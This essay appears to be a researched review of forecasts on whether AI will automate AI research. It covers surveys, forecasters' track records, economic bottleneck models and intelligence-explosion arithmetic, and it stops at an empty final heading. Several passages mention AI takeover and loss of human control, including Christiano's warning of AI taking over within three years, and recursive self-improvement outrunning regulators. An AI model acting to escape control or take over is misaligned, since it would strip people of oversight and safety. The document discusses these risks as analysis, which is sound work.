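The question was about method and did not mention dates. A respondent could expect current approaches to fail and better ones to appear within five years. The meaning of "current approaches" has also changed since then, because companies rely more on training by trial and error, longer reasoning and software that lets models work as agents. A respondent who took scaling to mean more pretraining could have been right and still been surprised by what AI could do in 2026.

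In a 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts, 2,778 researchers gave, in aggregate, a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047. The previous year's survey had put that date at 2060. When AI Impacts asked when machines could fully take over every occupation, the answer was 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two dates ought to be close together. The 69-year difference suggests that many respondents had no settled view, and that "decades" partly reflected how AI Impacts phrased the question.

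For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively, and 20 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Those at leading companies mostly saw a clear path to it through steady improvement, while academics more often saw large obstacles that would take new concepts to overcome. Computing power came up as a possible limit in eleven interviews, and data in five.

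Fifteen participants distinguished between coming up with research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected coming up with ideas to be harder to automate. One doctoral student said that most ideas are mediocre, a few matter enormously, and experts with decades of experience struggle to tell them apart. Models tend to learn what is typical in their data, so they are most likely to miss the exceptional ideas. Two other participants thought that AI could already produce plenty of ideas and that the hard part was rejecting the bad ones. Both accounts are consistent with Epoch's finding that models reuse existing ideas and struggle to identify the important results.

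The proportions are not a reliable measure of what AI researchers in general think, because Field and colleagues did not choose the 182 people they invited at random, and found ten of the 25 participants through personal recommendations and an AI safety programme. Their explanation of the divide is more useful. People at the companies said they had watched one objection after another turn out to be false. Academics remembered decades of broken promises, and one said that talk of an intelligence explosion could get a researcher "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Some also pointed out that companies have investors to impress. Each side has a plausible reason to think the other is biased, so it helps to look at whose predictions came true.

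### The record of past forecasts

Many past AI forecasts, including Good's, were far too early, but forecasters in the last few years have mostly underestimated progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with eighteen months of results. Todd has a stake in the outcome because he argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a real possibility, but he also scored himself and found that he had underestimated progress too. The table shows some of his comparisons and one from Williams about superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting world events.

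| What people forecast | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| AI solves an unsolved maths problem, such as a Millennium problem | Median AI researcher, December 2024: about 2054 | September 2026 |
| AI achieves a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | Superforecasters, 2022: 2.3% chance | July 2025 |
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems | Todd, August 2025: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
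| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd, August 2025: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | April 2026 |

The first row is the most damaging to the case for decades. More than a thousand researchers who had published at leading conferences answered that survey, and their typical answer was 28 years too late on a question that was settled less than two years afterward. Todd himself had given only a 7% chance of such a solution by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, did predict it in July 2025, and Marcus called that forecast "pure fantasy". *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that in November 2025 the median expert on a standing panel still gave only a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially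 help to solve, a Millennium problem by 2040. Most of the panel's other forecasts also implied far slower progress than those of AI company leaders.

The organisation behind that panel has also checked older forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that both experts and superforecasters had underestimated progress on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading.

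Forecasters did better when they looked only one year ahead. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, volunteers' forecasts for 2025 were about right on benchmarks but too low on AI companies' revenue. The exception among the benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, was a cybersecurity test on which the median forecast was 20 points too low, apparently in part because people had not extended the existing trend. Todd explains his own mistakes similarly. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he wrongly assumed it would slow partway back to its old rate.

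Most of these forecasts are about things that are easy to count, and mathematics is the field where AI has done best, so they are weaker evidence about open-ended research. Todd and most other forecasters correctly predicted that AI would have no large effect on employment or economic output by now. Todd found that AI company leaders were the main group to be too optimistic, though only slightly, since what they expected in six months usually took six to eighteen.

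### Whether "decades" still has support

Some of the best-known people in the field now expect AGI within a few years. In November 2026, Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg put the chance of "minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65%, according to the news site Digg. His co-founder Demis Hassabis expects AGI within two to three years, The Free Press Journal reported in October. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, told a Toronto audience that he saw a high risk of AI taking over within three years, according to Forbes Australia.

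These forecasts are about different things. Legg's minimal AGI can do the mental work that people can typically do, but a typical person could not replace a leading researcher. Hassabis means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, which is close to what the sceptics say is missing. Christiano warns about losing control of AI, which might happen before it could do every part of research.

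Todd's rule of allowing up to three times as long as a company leader predicts would put Hassabis's forecast for AGI between 2028 and 2035. The rule is only a rough guide, because it comes from short forecasts over a short period, but even with that allowance AGI is not decades away. For it to take decades, progress would have to stall soon, or the methods that have overcome several earlier weaknesses would have to fail on the remaining ones, in judgement and in choosing problems. Either could happen. Epoch's results are a reason to take the second possibility seriously, but they cover a single generation of models, so they can't show that a weakness will last for twenty years.

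AI able to replace AI researchers may therefore still be decades away, but we no longer have much reason to think this is the most likely outcome. The case for decades is stronger in sciences that need skilled manual work. Williams, who considers himself a sceptic, thinks the best sceptical arguments show at most that change will be slower and more uneven than enthusiasts expect. They don't show that enthusiasts are wrong about the direction of change, and he thinks sceptics should plan for the chance that enthusiasts are also right about its speed.

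## The case that progress stays at a human pace even with very capable AI

Some people think technological change could stay slow even if AI becomes very capable. They accept that machines may do much or all of a researcher's work, and some expect AI to keep improving fast. But they doubt that technology as a whole would speed up greatly, because research is only one step in turning an idea into a change in the world, and they expect the other steps to take about as long as before.

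### Amdahl's law

Computer engineers use a formula called Amdahl's law to work out how much faster a program will run when they speed up part of it. If a share p of the running time goes on work that becomes s times faster, the whole program becomes faster by a factor of:

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

The formula works for any process whose steps follow one another. Suppose a project takes 100 days, and AI does 90 days of that work 100 times faster. Those 90 days shrink to 0.9, the other ten don't change, and the project takes 10.9 days. That is about 9 times faster, and even an infinitely fast AI could not make the project more than ten times faster.

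The law treats the slow steps as fixed, but in practice they often aren't. Before AI arrives, halving the ten slow days would shorten the project by 5%. Afterwards, halving them would shorten it by almost half, so whoever runs the project has a much better reason to try. The case for a human pace therefore depends on whether people can speed up the slow steps once those steps hold up the rest of the work.

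### When discovering a drug takes no time

A drug might need five years of discovery and laboratory work, seven years of trials in patients and one year of review by regulators. These are round numbers for illustration, but many drugs take about this long. If AI made the discovery and laboratory work instant, eight of the thirteen years would remain, and the drug would arrive only about 1.6 times as fast. Instant review would save one more year. Some of the trial time can't be shortened without changing what the trial measures, because it takes at least three years to observe whether a treatment prevents relapses for three years.

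But an eight-year delay does not limit how many drugs arrive. If AI found a hundred times as many good candidates and hospitals could test them all at once, patients would wait eight years and then get new drugs a hundred times as fast. The supply of patients, doctors and money for trials limits the number. AI could also get more drugs from that supply by choosing better candidates. Most drugs that enter trials fail, so if AI doubled the success rate, the same trials would produce twice as many drugs, though each would still take eight years.

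Waiting for experimental results slows progress more when each step depends on the result of the last. If researchers have to see a trial fail before they know which theory of a disease to drop, ten rounds of learning take ten trials, run one after another, however fast the researchers think between them. The case that progress stays at a human pace is strongest in fields like this.

Moderna designed its Covid-19 vaccine within days of scientists publishing the virus's genome in January 2020, and American regulators authorised it that December. Testing and production took nearly all of those eleven months. They would normally have taken years, but governments paid for stages to run side by side, and the virus was so common that trials got results quickly, neither of which is true for most diseases.

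### Weak links in the economy

Economists call a step that delays everything else a weak link. In 1993, the economist Michael Kremer built a model of economic development in which one bad component can ruin the whole product. He was partly inspired by the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 because rubber seals called O-rings had gone brittle in the cold.

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied similar reasoning to AI in 2017. In their model, making anything takes many tasks, and automation moves tasks from people to machines. Growth could become explosive if AI took over all the tasks in producing both goods and ideas. Otherwise, as *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) summarises their result, the sectors that are hard to improve limit growth.

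Past technologies give this case some support. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a blog post by the managing editor of the journal that published Charles Jones's latest article on AI, quotes Jones's comparison of AI with computers. An ordinary desktop computer is about 100 million times as powerful as the best computers of the early 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times as productive, and American income per person has kept growing by about 2% a year. Electricity, antibiotics and the internet didn't change that rate either. If ideas get harder to find, all these inventions may have been necessary just to keep growth at 2%, and AI may be the next one needed. But none of those technologies could do a researcher's whole job, which weakens the comparison.

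Jones and Tonetti calculate how much an economy would gain if machines did some of its tasks infinitely well and nothing else changed. Let s be the share of the economy's costs that goes on those tasks, and σ (sigma) the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one task can stand in for another. Output then rises by a factor of:

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

When σ is one half, the exponent is 1 and the formula is the same as Amdahl's law with an infinitely fast machine, except that it uses shares of cost instead of shares of time. When σ is lower, tasks are worse substitutes for each other and the gain is smaller. When σ reaches 1, no task is essential, so doing even one infinitely well makes output infinite. The table applies the formula to software, which is about 2% of the American economy, and to all cognitive work, which Jones and Tonetti take to be a third of it.

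| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Gain from infinitely good software | Gain from infinitely good cognitive work |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.7% | 14% |
| 0.3 (Jones and Tonetti's choice) | 0.9% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% |
| 1 | no limit | no limit |

The figures in the software column are small for any σ well below 1. Those in the cognitive column depend heavily on σ, and nobody has measured how well tasks will substitute for each other in an economy with AGI. The formula also assumes that everyone the machines replace stays idle. If former office workers moved into nursing, building or running drug trials, those weak links would limit output less, and it would rise by more.

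These are one-off gains. To see how growth changes over time, Jones and Tonetti simulate an economy in which automation produces ideas, which produce more automation. In one version, machines keep improving at the rate they have across American business since 1950. Growth speeds up, but reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are just 13% higher than if growth had stayed constant. In the other version, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth then passes 6% by 2030 and gets close to 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

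Jones and Tonetti's model predicts a slow acceleration in growth that lasts for generations, but a fairly small measurement error would change that prediction to an eventual explosion. The model combines all its feedback into one number, and growth eventually explodes if that number is above 1. It is 0.95 for American business as a whole and 2.06 for the computer industry. Even with a value of 0.95, and population growth of 1% a year, their formula for the very long run gives economic growth of about 19% a year.

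Both versions also base their assumptions about speed on past machines. *Bridging Distant Ideas* contrasts them with a model by Davidson and colleagues, in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation spreads across tasks fast enough. AI that could suddenly do all cognitive work would spread automation that fast, at least across desk work. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes most of the disagreement between the two groups to how seriously they take weak links. They also disagree because economists tend to model AI as a faster version of earlier machines, while people at AI companies picture something that replaces the worker.

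Economic output is also an imperfect measure of whether people can follow what is happening. A world in which machines did all office work infinitely well would be very strange to live in, even if output rose by only 19%. Conversable Economist suggests that better health or clean energy from AI research could matter more to people than AI's effect on growth.

### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue for a broader version of this position in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They compare AI to electricity and the internet. By "normal" they mean that AI will change society as other powerful technologies have, through many people's decisions about how to use it, and that people can and should stay in control of it.

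For AI, Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish invention, which produces new methods and more capable models, from innovation, which turns the models into useful products, and diffusion, which spreads the products through society. In a later guide on their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, they split diffusion into two parts. Individuals have to learn how to use a product, and organisations and laws may also have to change. The second part is harder because it often requires many parties to act together. For example, American air traffic control still runs on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, even though the problems caused by failing to modernise are obvious.

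Factories took a long time to adopt electricity for similar reasons. Edison was experimenting with electric light in the 1870s, but electrification took about fifty years to transform the economy. In testimony to the US Senate's banking committee, Rinehart (2026) quotes the economic historian Paul David, who called the electric factory "a long-delayed and far from automatic business".

One of their own examples suggests that diffusion can also be quick. Nearly a year after AI companies released models that reason at length before they answer, hardly anyone was using them, because people had to select them from an awkward menu. Then OpenAI made ChatGPT choose automatically when to use such a model, and use rose dramatically. Better AI may remove many such barriers by being easier to use, but it can't as easily remove barriers that come from law or disagreements between organisations.

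Narayanan and Kapoor think AI research is nowhere near recursive self-improvement, but their argument doesn't depend on that. They argue that the obstacles to building and deploying powerful AI lie largely outside the AI, so a system can't overcome them by improving its own design. For example, a hospital's procurement rules would still apply to a model that had rewritten itself. They add that many of these limits *should* stay outside the AI, which makes their position partly a proposal for how to govern it. Because they predict slow effects however capable models are, a model's performance isn't evidence for or against their view.

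This reply is convincing about hospitals and courts but much less so about AI companies, because AI research probably faces fewer outside obstacles than any other use of AI. A company that trains a better model can use it to develop the next one the same day, without waiting for customers or regulators, or for another organization to change how it works.

By late 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan were paying more attention to this possibility. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced STABL, a research organisation whose subjects include progress towards recursive self-improvement. They sort opinions by whether people think AI could transform society and whether they think obstacles outside the technology seriously limit its effects. Many AI company leaders believe AI could transform society but don't see the obstacles as a serious limit, because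 they expect superintelligence to overcome them. People who defend existing professions and procedures take the obstacles seriously but not AI's potential. Kapoor and colleagues take both seriously, and say few others do.

They still expect the speed of human and organisational change to limit the pace of progress, but they think people should ask whether each obstacle can be removed. If clinical trials would stop AI from curing diseases quickly, they want to know what prevents researchers from doing more of the testing by computer simulation, and how regulators could work differently. They cite resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers as an obstacle not worth keeping. If reforms like these succeeded, progress would speed up, so a forecast of slow progress based on today's institutions might prove wrong because people took it seriously and changed those institutions.

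### What critics of the normal view dispute

The most detailed reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, accepts much of the forecast. Its author thinks Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong that the labour market will still be recognisable in 2035. The objection is that slow change can still be unlike any earlier change. If a hospital takes ten years to adopt a machine, we learn something about the hospital but very little about what the machine will eventually do. Earlier technologies helped people think, while AI does some of the thinking itself, so electricity may be the wrong comparison.

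The reply also disputes the claim that AI will remain a tool that makes people more capable. For some years after computers beat the best chess players, a person working with a computer could beat a computer alone, but by about 2013 the person added nothing. Narayanan and Kapoor regard chess as a special case because speed matters so much, and they expect people with simple tools to hold their own in areas such as political forecasting. The reply's counterexample is predicting the shapes of proteins, where human methods had levelled off at about 40% accuracy before Google DeepMind's AlphaFold reached about 90%. If most research resembles chess or protein prediction, people would stop making the discoveries, even if society absorbed them slowly.

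The blogger theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, thinks the disagreement depends entirely on whether AI can learn to do everything people do. Companies could pay people to record themselves doing any job and train AI on the recordings, and theahura has yet to hear why this would fail for any particular skill, including managing other AI systems. This is a serious challenge to the argument that human labour will be a weak link. New firms run largely by AI might also take business from older firms that are slow to adapt, so progress wouldn't have to wait for them. But some delays don't depend on labour. An AI doctor would still have to wait three years for a three-year trial to finish, and an AI-run drug company would still need a regulator's permission.

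Slow adoption also protects people only from effects that depend on adoption. A criminal can use AI to attack a hospital's computers even if the hospital hasn't agreed to use a new AI diagnostic system. Jones points out that weak links may bring the dangers of AI sooner even as they delay its benefits, because breaking one link can break a whole chain. His example is someone using AI that is superhuman at software to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory. Institutions could therefore have only months to prepare for an attack, even if they take decades to absorb the benefits.

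### Lossy self-improvement

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues that AI's own progress will meet friction too. In *Lossy self-improvement* (Interconnects, March 2026), he accepts that models already help to build their successors and expects "momentous, socially destabilizing changes" within a few years. But he thinks each round of improvement will lose much of its effect, so progress will look more linear than exponential in retrospect.

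Lambert's first reason is that the research AI can automate is too narrow. AI agents are good at improving a single measured result, such as how well a model predicts text, while the best researchers make many ideas work together without making anything else worse. He says that in the last stages of training a leading model, over 90% of the difficulty lies in the last 1% to 3% of performance. He remembers similar excitement during his doctorate about software that would design AI models automatically, but that software never changed his job.

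Lambert's main reason is Amdahl's law. A researcher who switches from writing code by hand to directing three or four AI agents gains a great deal. Some people can find useful work for thirty or forty agents a day, but very few could for three or four hundred. Copies of the same model also tend to suggest the same things, so ten thousand of them are much less useful than ten thousand different researchers. The intuition of the few best people and the time experiments take to run then limit progress. Company leaders will also still argue over which projects get the computing power.

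The limit on how many agents a person can direct would disappear if AI could direct them as well as the best researchers do. Lambert expects AI managers to run into the same trouble, but that is a judgement about how AI will develop. It doesn't follow from the arithmetic of Amdahl's law, which can't establish whether choosing the next experiment will remain a human job. Lambert expects his lossy era to last "a few years" and allows that AI could replace most remote workers in the meantime, so he is arguing mainly against a sudden leap and gives little reason to expect a human pace for decades.

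### Fast AI research in a slow economy

Cunningham and colleagues distinguish between narrow and broad capabilities, and this distinction explains how AI research could speed up sharply while the rest of the economy hardly changes. Better algorithms improve the narrow capabilities that AI research needs, and AI uses those capabilities to find still better algorithms. This loop doesn't depend on broad capabilities, so AI could improve itself ever faster without getting much better at other work, such as running a clinic.

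The economic gains depend on what share of each algorithmic improvement carries over into broad capabilities, and on whether that share stays the same as algorithms get better. Cunningham and colleagues think it could fall. Computers already beat people at many well-defined optimisation problems, so AI might surpass human researchers at improving algorithms but lack the data to surpass people in messier kinds of work. Even this narrow acceleration would make regulators' work harder, because AI would have changed several times since they wrote their rules.

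The separation is a simplification, as Cunningham and colleagues say, and it might not last. An AI trying only to raise a benchmark score could find a way to learn from very few examples, which would help with nearly everything. The two sides also affect each other through money and politics. AI companies need revenue or investors to pay for their computing power, and customers outside software may not keep paying for better mathematics. Local opposition has also slowed construction, with at least twenty American data-centre projects cancelled in the first three months of 2026.

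### More code, but not much more software

So far, AI has had a larger effect on the early steps of a process than on the later ones. According to a September 2026 MIT Sloan article, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%. Downloads did not rise to match.

This is roughly what Amdahl's law would predict. If writing code were a little over a third of the work of releasing software, and design, review, testing and talking to customers were the rest, writing code 2.8 times faster would raise releases by about 30%. Much of the extra code may also not have been worth releasing, though a study of 802 developers by He and colleagues (July 2026) gives some reason to doubt that. After their employer ordered them to double their output with AI, they submitted twice as many code changes, and the share later undone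 did not rise. But code can work without anybody needing it, and the flat downloads suggest that users' time and attention are bottlenecks too.

AI is widely used, but not very intensively. A quarter of American businesses use it, including more than 60% of computing and publishing firms, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in December 2026. Gallup found in the third quarter that 53% of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it daily. The pattern was similar in August 2024, when 40% of American adults had used generative AI but it accounted for between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours, according to figures that Narayanan and Kapoor cite.

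Effects on business results are harder to find. In McKinsey's 2026 survey, 37% of companies reported some effect of AI on operating profit, the same share as before. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives by Yotzov and colleagues. Nine in ten saw no effect of AI on their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives surveyed expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years.

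These figures fit the case for slow diffusion, but they would look much the same if AI were not yet good enough at most jobs. The November results on freelance projects suggest that it isn't. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning* adds that earlier technological revolutions took years or decades to appear in economic data, because businesses first had to reorganise around them. AI has changed so much in the past year that many of the executives were describing tools already out of date.

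## The case that AI doing AI research would end the human pace

Chan and colleagues think AI progress could speed up far more than the slow pace of the wider economy would suggest, because AI companies can immediately put each new model to work on the next. They expect AI to do most, and possibly all, AI research within a few years. If METR's recent trend continued, AI could by mid-2028 complete research projects that take people several months. Chan's co-authors include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, whose companies are trying to automate AI research.

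People would then no longer do the research, so the pace would no longer be human in the first of the three senses. Whether people could still understand the results, or adapt to them in time, would depend on how much faster progress became and how long the speedup lasted.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, sets out the argument in more detail. A software intelligence explosion would come from better software alone, running on a fixed stock of chips. "Software" means everything except the chips, including model designs, training methods, training data and the programs that let models use tools. Assuming a fixed stock makes an explosion harder to achieve, since companies would in fact keep buying chips.

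### Why software could improve first

A better chip design adds little computing power until somebody has built the factories to make the chips and the data centres to house them, which takes years. A better training method can go into the next training run, and a more efficient way of running models works on the chips a company already has. Chan and colleagues use an estimate that software improvements halve the compute needed to train a model of given ability every four and a half months, roughly a sixfold reduction each year.

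The same chips could also run millions of automated researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone can generate about ten trillion tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) a day. In one set of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, the length of a researcher's working day. At that rate, ten trillion tokens would be enough for 20 million researchers. Chan and colleagues allow for a tenfold error either way, which gives a range of 2 million to 200 million, compared with the thousands that leading AI companies employ.

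The estimate assumes that an AI as good as an expert would cost no more to run than today's models, which may be wrong at first. Eth and Davidson point out that the first such AI might have to think for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought. Ten million copies would then do the work of only a few thousand people. But the price of reaching a given level of performance has dropped between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task, partly because of better hardware. As prices fall, the same budget can run more copies, whereas the number of American researchers took some eighty years to grow 23-fold.

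Eth and Davidson guess that so many extra researchers might cut the time software efficiency takes to double from about six months to one or two. This sudden speedup would fade if ideas kept getting harder to find. An explosion requires software gains to increase the research workforce fast enough to more than offset the growing difficulty.

### When the loop speeds up

Jones's idea production function gives the condition. Let A now stand for the quality of AI software and L for the research workforce:

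dA/dt = L^λ · A^(1−β)

If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, doubling the efficiency of the software doubles the number of researchers those chips can run. L is then equal to kA, where k is a constant. Putting kA in place of L gives:

dA/dt = k^λ · A^(λ−β+1)

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

(dA/dt)/A = k^λ · A^(λ−β)

As software improves, the growth rate rises if the returns to research, r = λ/β, are above 1, stays constant if they equal 1, and falls if they are below 1.

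Suppose λ is 1. If r is 1.5, β is two thirds and each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(1/3), or about 1.26, so each doubling takes about 79% as long as the one before. If r is 0.7, β is about 1.43 and each doubling multiplies the growth rate by about 0.74, so each doubling takes 35% longer than the one before.

For the economy as a whole, r is only about a third, but it varies widely between technologies. The β of 0.2 for computer chips implies an r of 5. Chip progress has not exploded because a better chip doesn't design the next one by itself. If AI does design its successors, an r that hasn't caused an explosion in other technologies might cause one in AI.

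Progress could be fast for a while even with r below 1. Eth and Davidson work out a case in which r is 0.7 and the first doubling after full automation takes a month. The next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software improves about thirtyfold in ten months even as progress slows. That is perhaps about as much as AI now gains in a year from better software, better chips and higher spending combined. But this improvement would need no new chips, and it would start from systems that could already do a researcher's job.

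### How good the estimates of r are

Chan and colleagues take their figures from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025), which compares the growth of research effort with the growth of software efficiency in three fields: computer vision, language models and reinforcement learning, in which AI learns by trial and error. The paper's central estimates of r range from 1.2 to 1.9. For language models, the 90% interval is 1.07 to 3.21, so its lower end is just above the threshold. The intervals for the other two fields are 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, so the data there are compatible with either an explosion or a slowdown.

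Chan and colleagues average the three fields and get a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. At those values, each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes four and a half months, nine doublings take about 17 months. Progress is then more than ten times as fast as today, and a year's worth of progress at the present rate would take about five weeks.

A λ of 1.40 is surprisingly high. It means that doubling the number of researchers produces about 2.6 times as much progress, while economists normally assume less than twice as much. With λ at 1 and the same r, the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months instead of 17. But the calculation starts from today's pace and leaves out the jump when millions of automated researchers first start work, which would shorten the time. The exact number of months matters much less than whether r is above 1.

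Ho and Whitfill themselves doubt this. They measured research effort by counting published papers on language models, which leaves out ideas from other fields. The transformer, the design behind most language models, relies on a technique that came largely from computer vision. They also had only an average growth rate for software, so they had to assume steady progress.

Another estimate measures research effort directly, using OpenAI's staff and computing power from 2022 to 2025. Staff grew about 2.3-fold a year and compute 3.7-fold. Weighted by what companies spend on each, the two together grew about 3.2-fold a year, while software efficiency grew threefold. That puts r at about 0.95, just below the threshold. Including academic research would probably raise r, because academia has grown more slowly.

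Other errors could also be large. Compute grew rapidly throughout the period, and some software advances help much more at large scale, so some of the apparent improvement in software may come from having more chips. That would make the estimates of r too high. But most estimates leave out improvements made after the main training run, which would make them too low. They also tend to treat better AI as just more AI, although many mediocre researchers may never match one brilliant one. Eth and Davidson's best guess for r was between 1 and 4, which they cut to between 0.5 and 2 to allow for fixed hardware. That range extends so far on both sides of 1 that nobody can say with confidence whether the loop would speed up.

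### Whether chips would hold it back

Automated researchers would need chips both to think and to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues treat these as separate inputs, either of which could weaken the feedback. If the stock of chips is fixed, the important question is how well more thinking can make up for a shortage of experiments. Economists measure this by the elasticity of substitution, σ.

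The table shows how much faster a laboratory would progress if it suddenly had a hundred times as much thinking but no extra chips for experiments. The laboratory's progress is assumed to depend equally on thinking and on experiments.

| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | With 100 times as much thinking | With unlimited thinking |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | no faster | no faster |
| 0.5 | 2 times as fast | 2 times |
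| 0.7 | 4 times | 5 times |
| 0.83 | 6 times | 30 times |
| 1 | 10 times | no limit |
| 2.58 | 35 times | no limit |

If σ is zero, every idea needs its own experiment, so the extra researchers have to wait their turn to run one. They can replace most of the experiments with reasoning if σ is high. The last column follows from the formula Jones and Tonetti apply to the economy, with thinking as half of the cost.

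Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their budgets between staff and chips. One method gave 2.58 and another gave −0.10, which are at opposite ends of the table. A negative value is impossible in their model, but −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

The methods differ in what they count as an experiment. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, and companies bought far more of it per employee. If any computing power is useful for research, this suggests that companies were replacing researchers with chips, and the estimate of σ is high. But leading models also grew so fast that an experiment near their full size became more expensive relative to wages. If research needs experiments of that size, companies were paying more for them because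 researchers couldn't replace them, and the estimate of σ is about zero.

The choice matters because, in Whitfill and Wu's model, a σ above 1 allows an explosion whenever r is above 1. With a fixed supply of chips, a σ below 1 rules one out unless ideas get easier to find as the field advances. If ideas did get easier to find, human researchers could set off an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

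Neither estimate deserves much confidence. The data consist of 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute over time, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. That assumption holds the number of full-size experiments constant, so the data can't show what happens when that number changes. They acknowledge that the near-zero estimate could be badly wrong for this reason.

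Ho and Whitfill consider the intermediate case, where σ is exactly 1. More thinking always helps in this case, but they put compute's weight in research at about two thirds, so thinking alone has only a third of the effect. They therefore divide r by three, which lowers their estimates from 1.2–1.9 to 0.4–0.6. This adjustment for fixed chips turns the best-known evidence for an explosion into evidence for a slowdown. Chan and colleagues call the evidence on compute mixed, and their 17-month figure applies only if no such bottleneck appears.

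The fullest reply is Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), also by Davidson. Epoch AI had pointed out that σ is about 0.7 in American manufacturing, which would limit progress to five or six times its present speed. Davidson answers that economists measured σ where the ratio of workers to machines varied about twofold, and that automated research could change that ratio many thousandfold. Unlike a factory, an AI laboratory can also try ideas on small models, fix mistakes before an experiment starts and stop it as soon as the result is clear. OpenAI, for example, predicted some properties of GPT-4 from experiments that used less than a thousandth of its compute.

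Davidson adds that better software reduces the computing power each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. Sceptics reply that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest models, which grow as fast as software gets more efficient. Davidson answers that progress in algorithms hasn't slowed over the past ten years, even though the number of near-full-size experiments the world can run has fallen because the largest models have grown faster than the total supply of chips.

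This is good evidence against a σ of zero. It doesn't show that thinking alone made up for the missing experiments, because total compute was also rising and researchers could run many more small and medium-sized tests. Small tests may miss the best ideas, though. According to Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, the algorithmic improvements that help most at large scale are roughly the ones that need the most compute to find and confirm.

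Davidson concludes that σ in AI research is probably between 0.83 and 1, in which case compute would hardly matter at first but might stop an explosion later. Although he is one of the main proponents of the argument, he gave only a 10–40% chance that software alone could produce the equivalent of a hundred-thousandfold increase in training compute within a year. But that is a very demanding definition of an explosion. A thousandfold gain in a year would not meet it, yet would still far exceed anything AI companies have achieved so far.

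### A million researchers at once

Another weakness of the equation for r is that it allows progress to become arbitrarily fast if L is large enough. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, uses a robot factory to show why this can't be right. No number of engineers could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test each improvement before they can tell what to improve next.

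AI research has the same problem. Many steps in a training run depend on the results of earlier steps, so beyond a certain point, more chips allow more runs at once but don't make each run faster. A million AIs doing research would also have to avoid repeating each other's work, learn from each other's results and combine what they find. They have an advantage over humans here, because they can share code and records immediately and a new copy needs no training. But they tend to think alike. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

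Trammell adds what he calls parallelization technology to the model. This is anything that helps researchers divide up work and put it back together, such as simulators or software that coordinates teams of AI agents. If this technology improves at least as fast as the supply of researchers grows, an r above 1 still means an explosion. If it improves more slowly than that but faster than AI software, the explosion comes later. If it improves more slowly than AI software, automation may speed up progress without making it keep accelerating.

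Nobody knows which of these is most likely, because the growth of parallelization technology has barely been studied. Until now the world has had too few researchers for such technology to matter much, so past data can't settle the question. Trammell proposes an experiment in which increasingly large groups of AI agents work on the same problem, such as making a small language model cheaper to train, for the same amount of time. Researchers could then see at what group size the extra agents begin to duplicate work, and whether better coordination software raises that number. He still expects automated research to produce a technological explosion eventually, but thinks the usual evidence is little help in predicting when.

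### Missing data and long training runs

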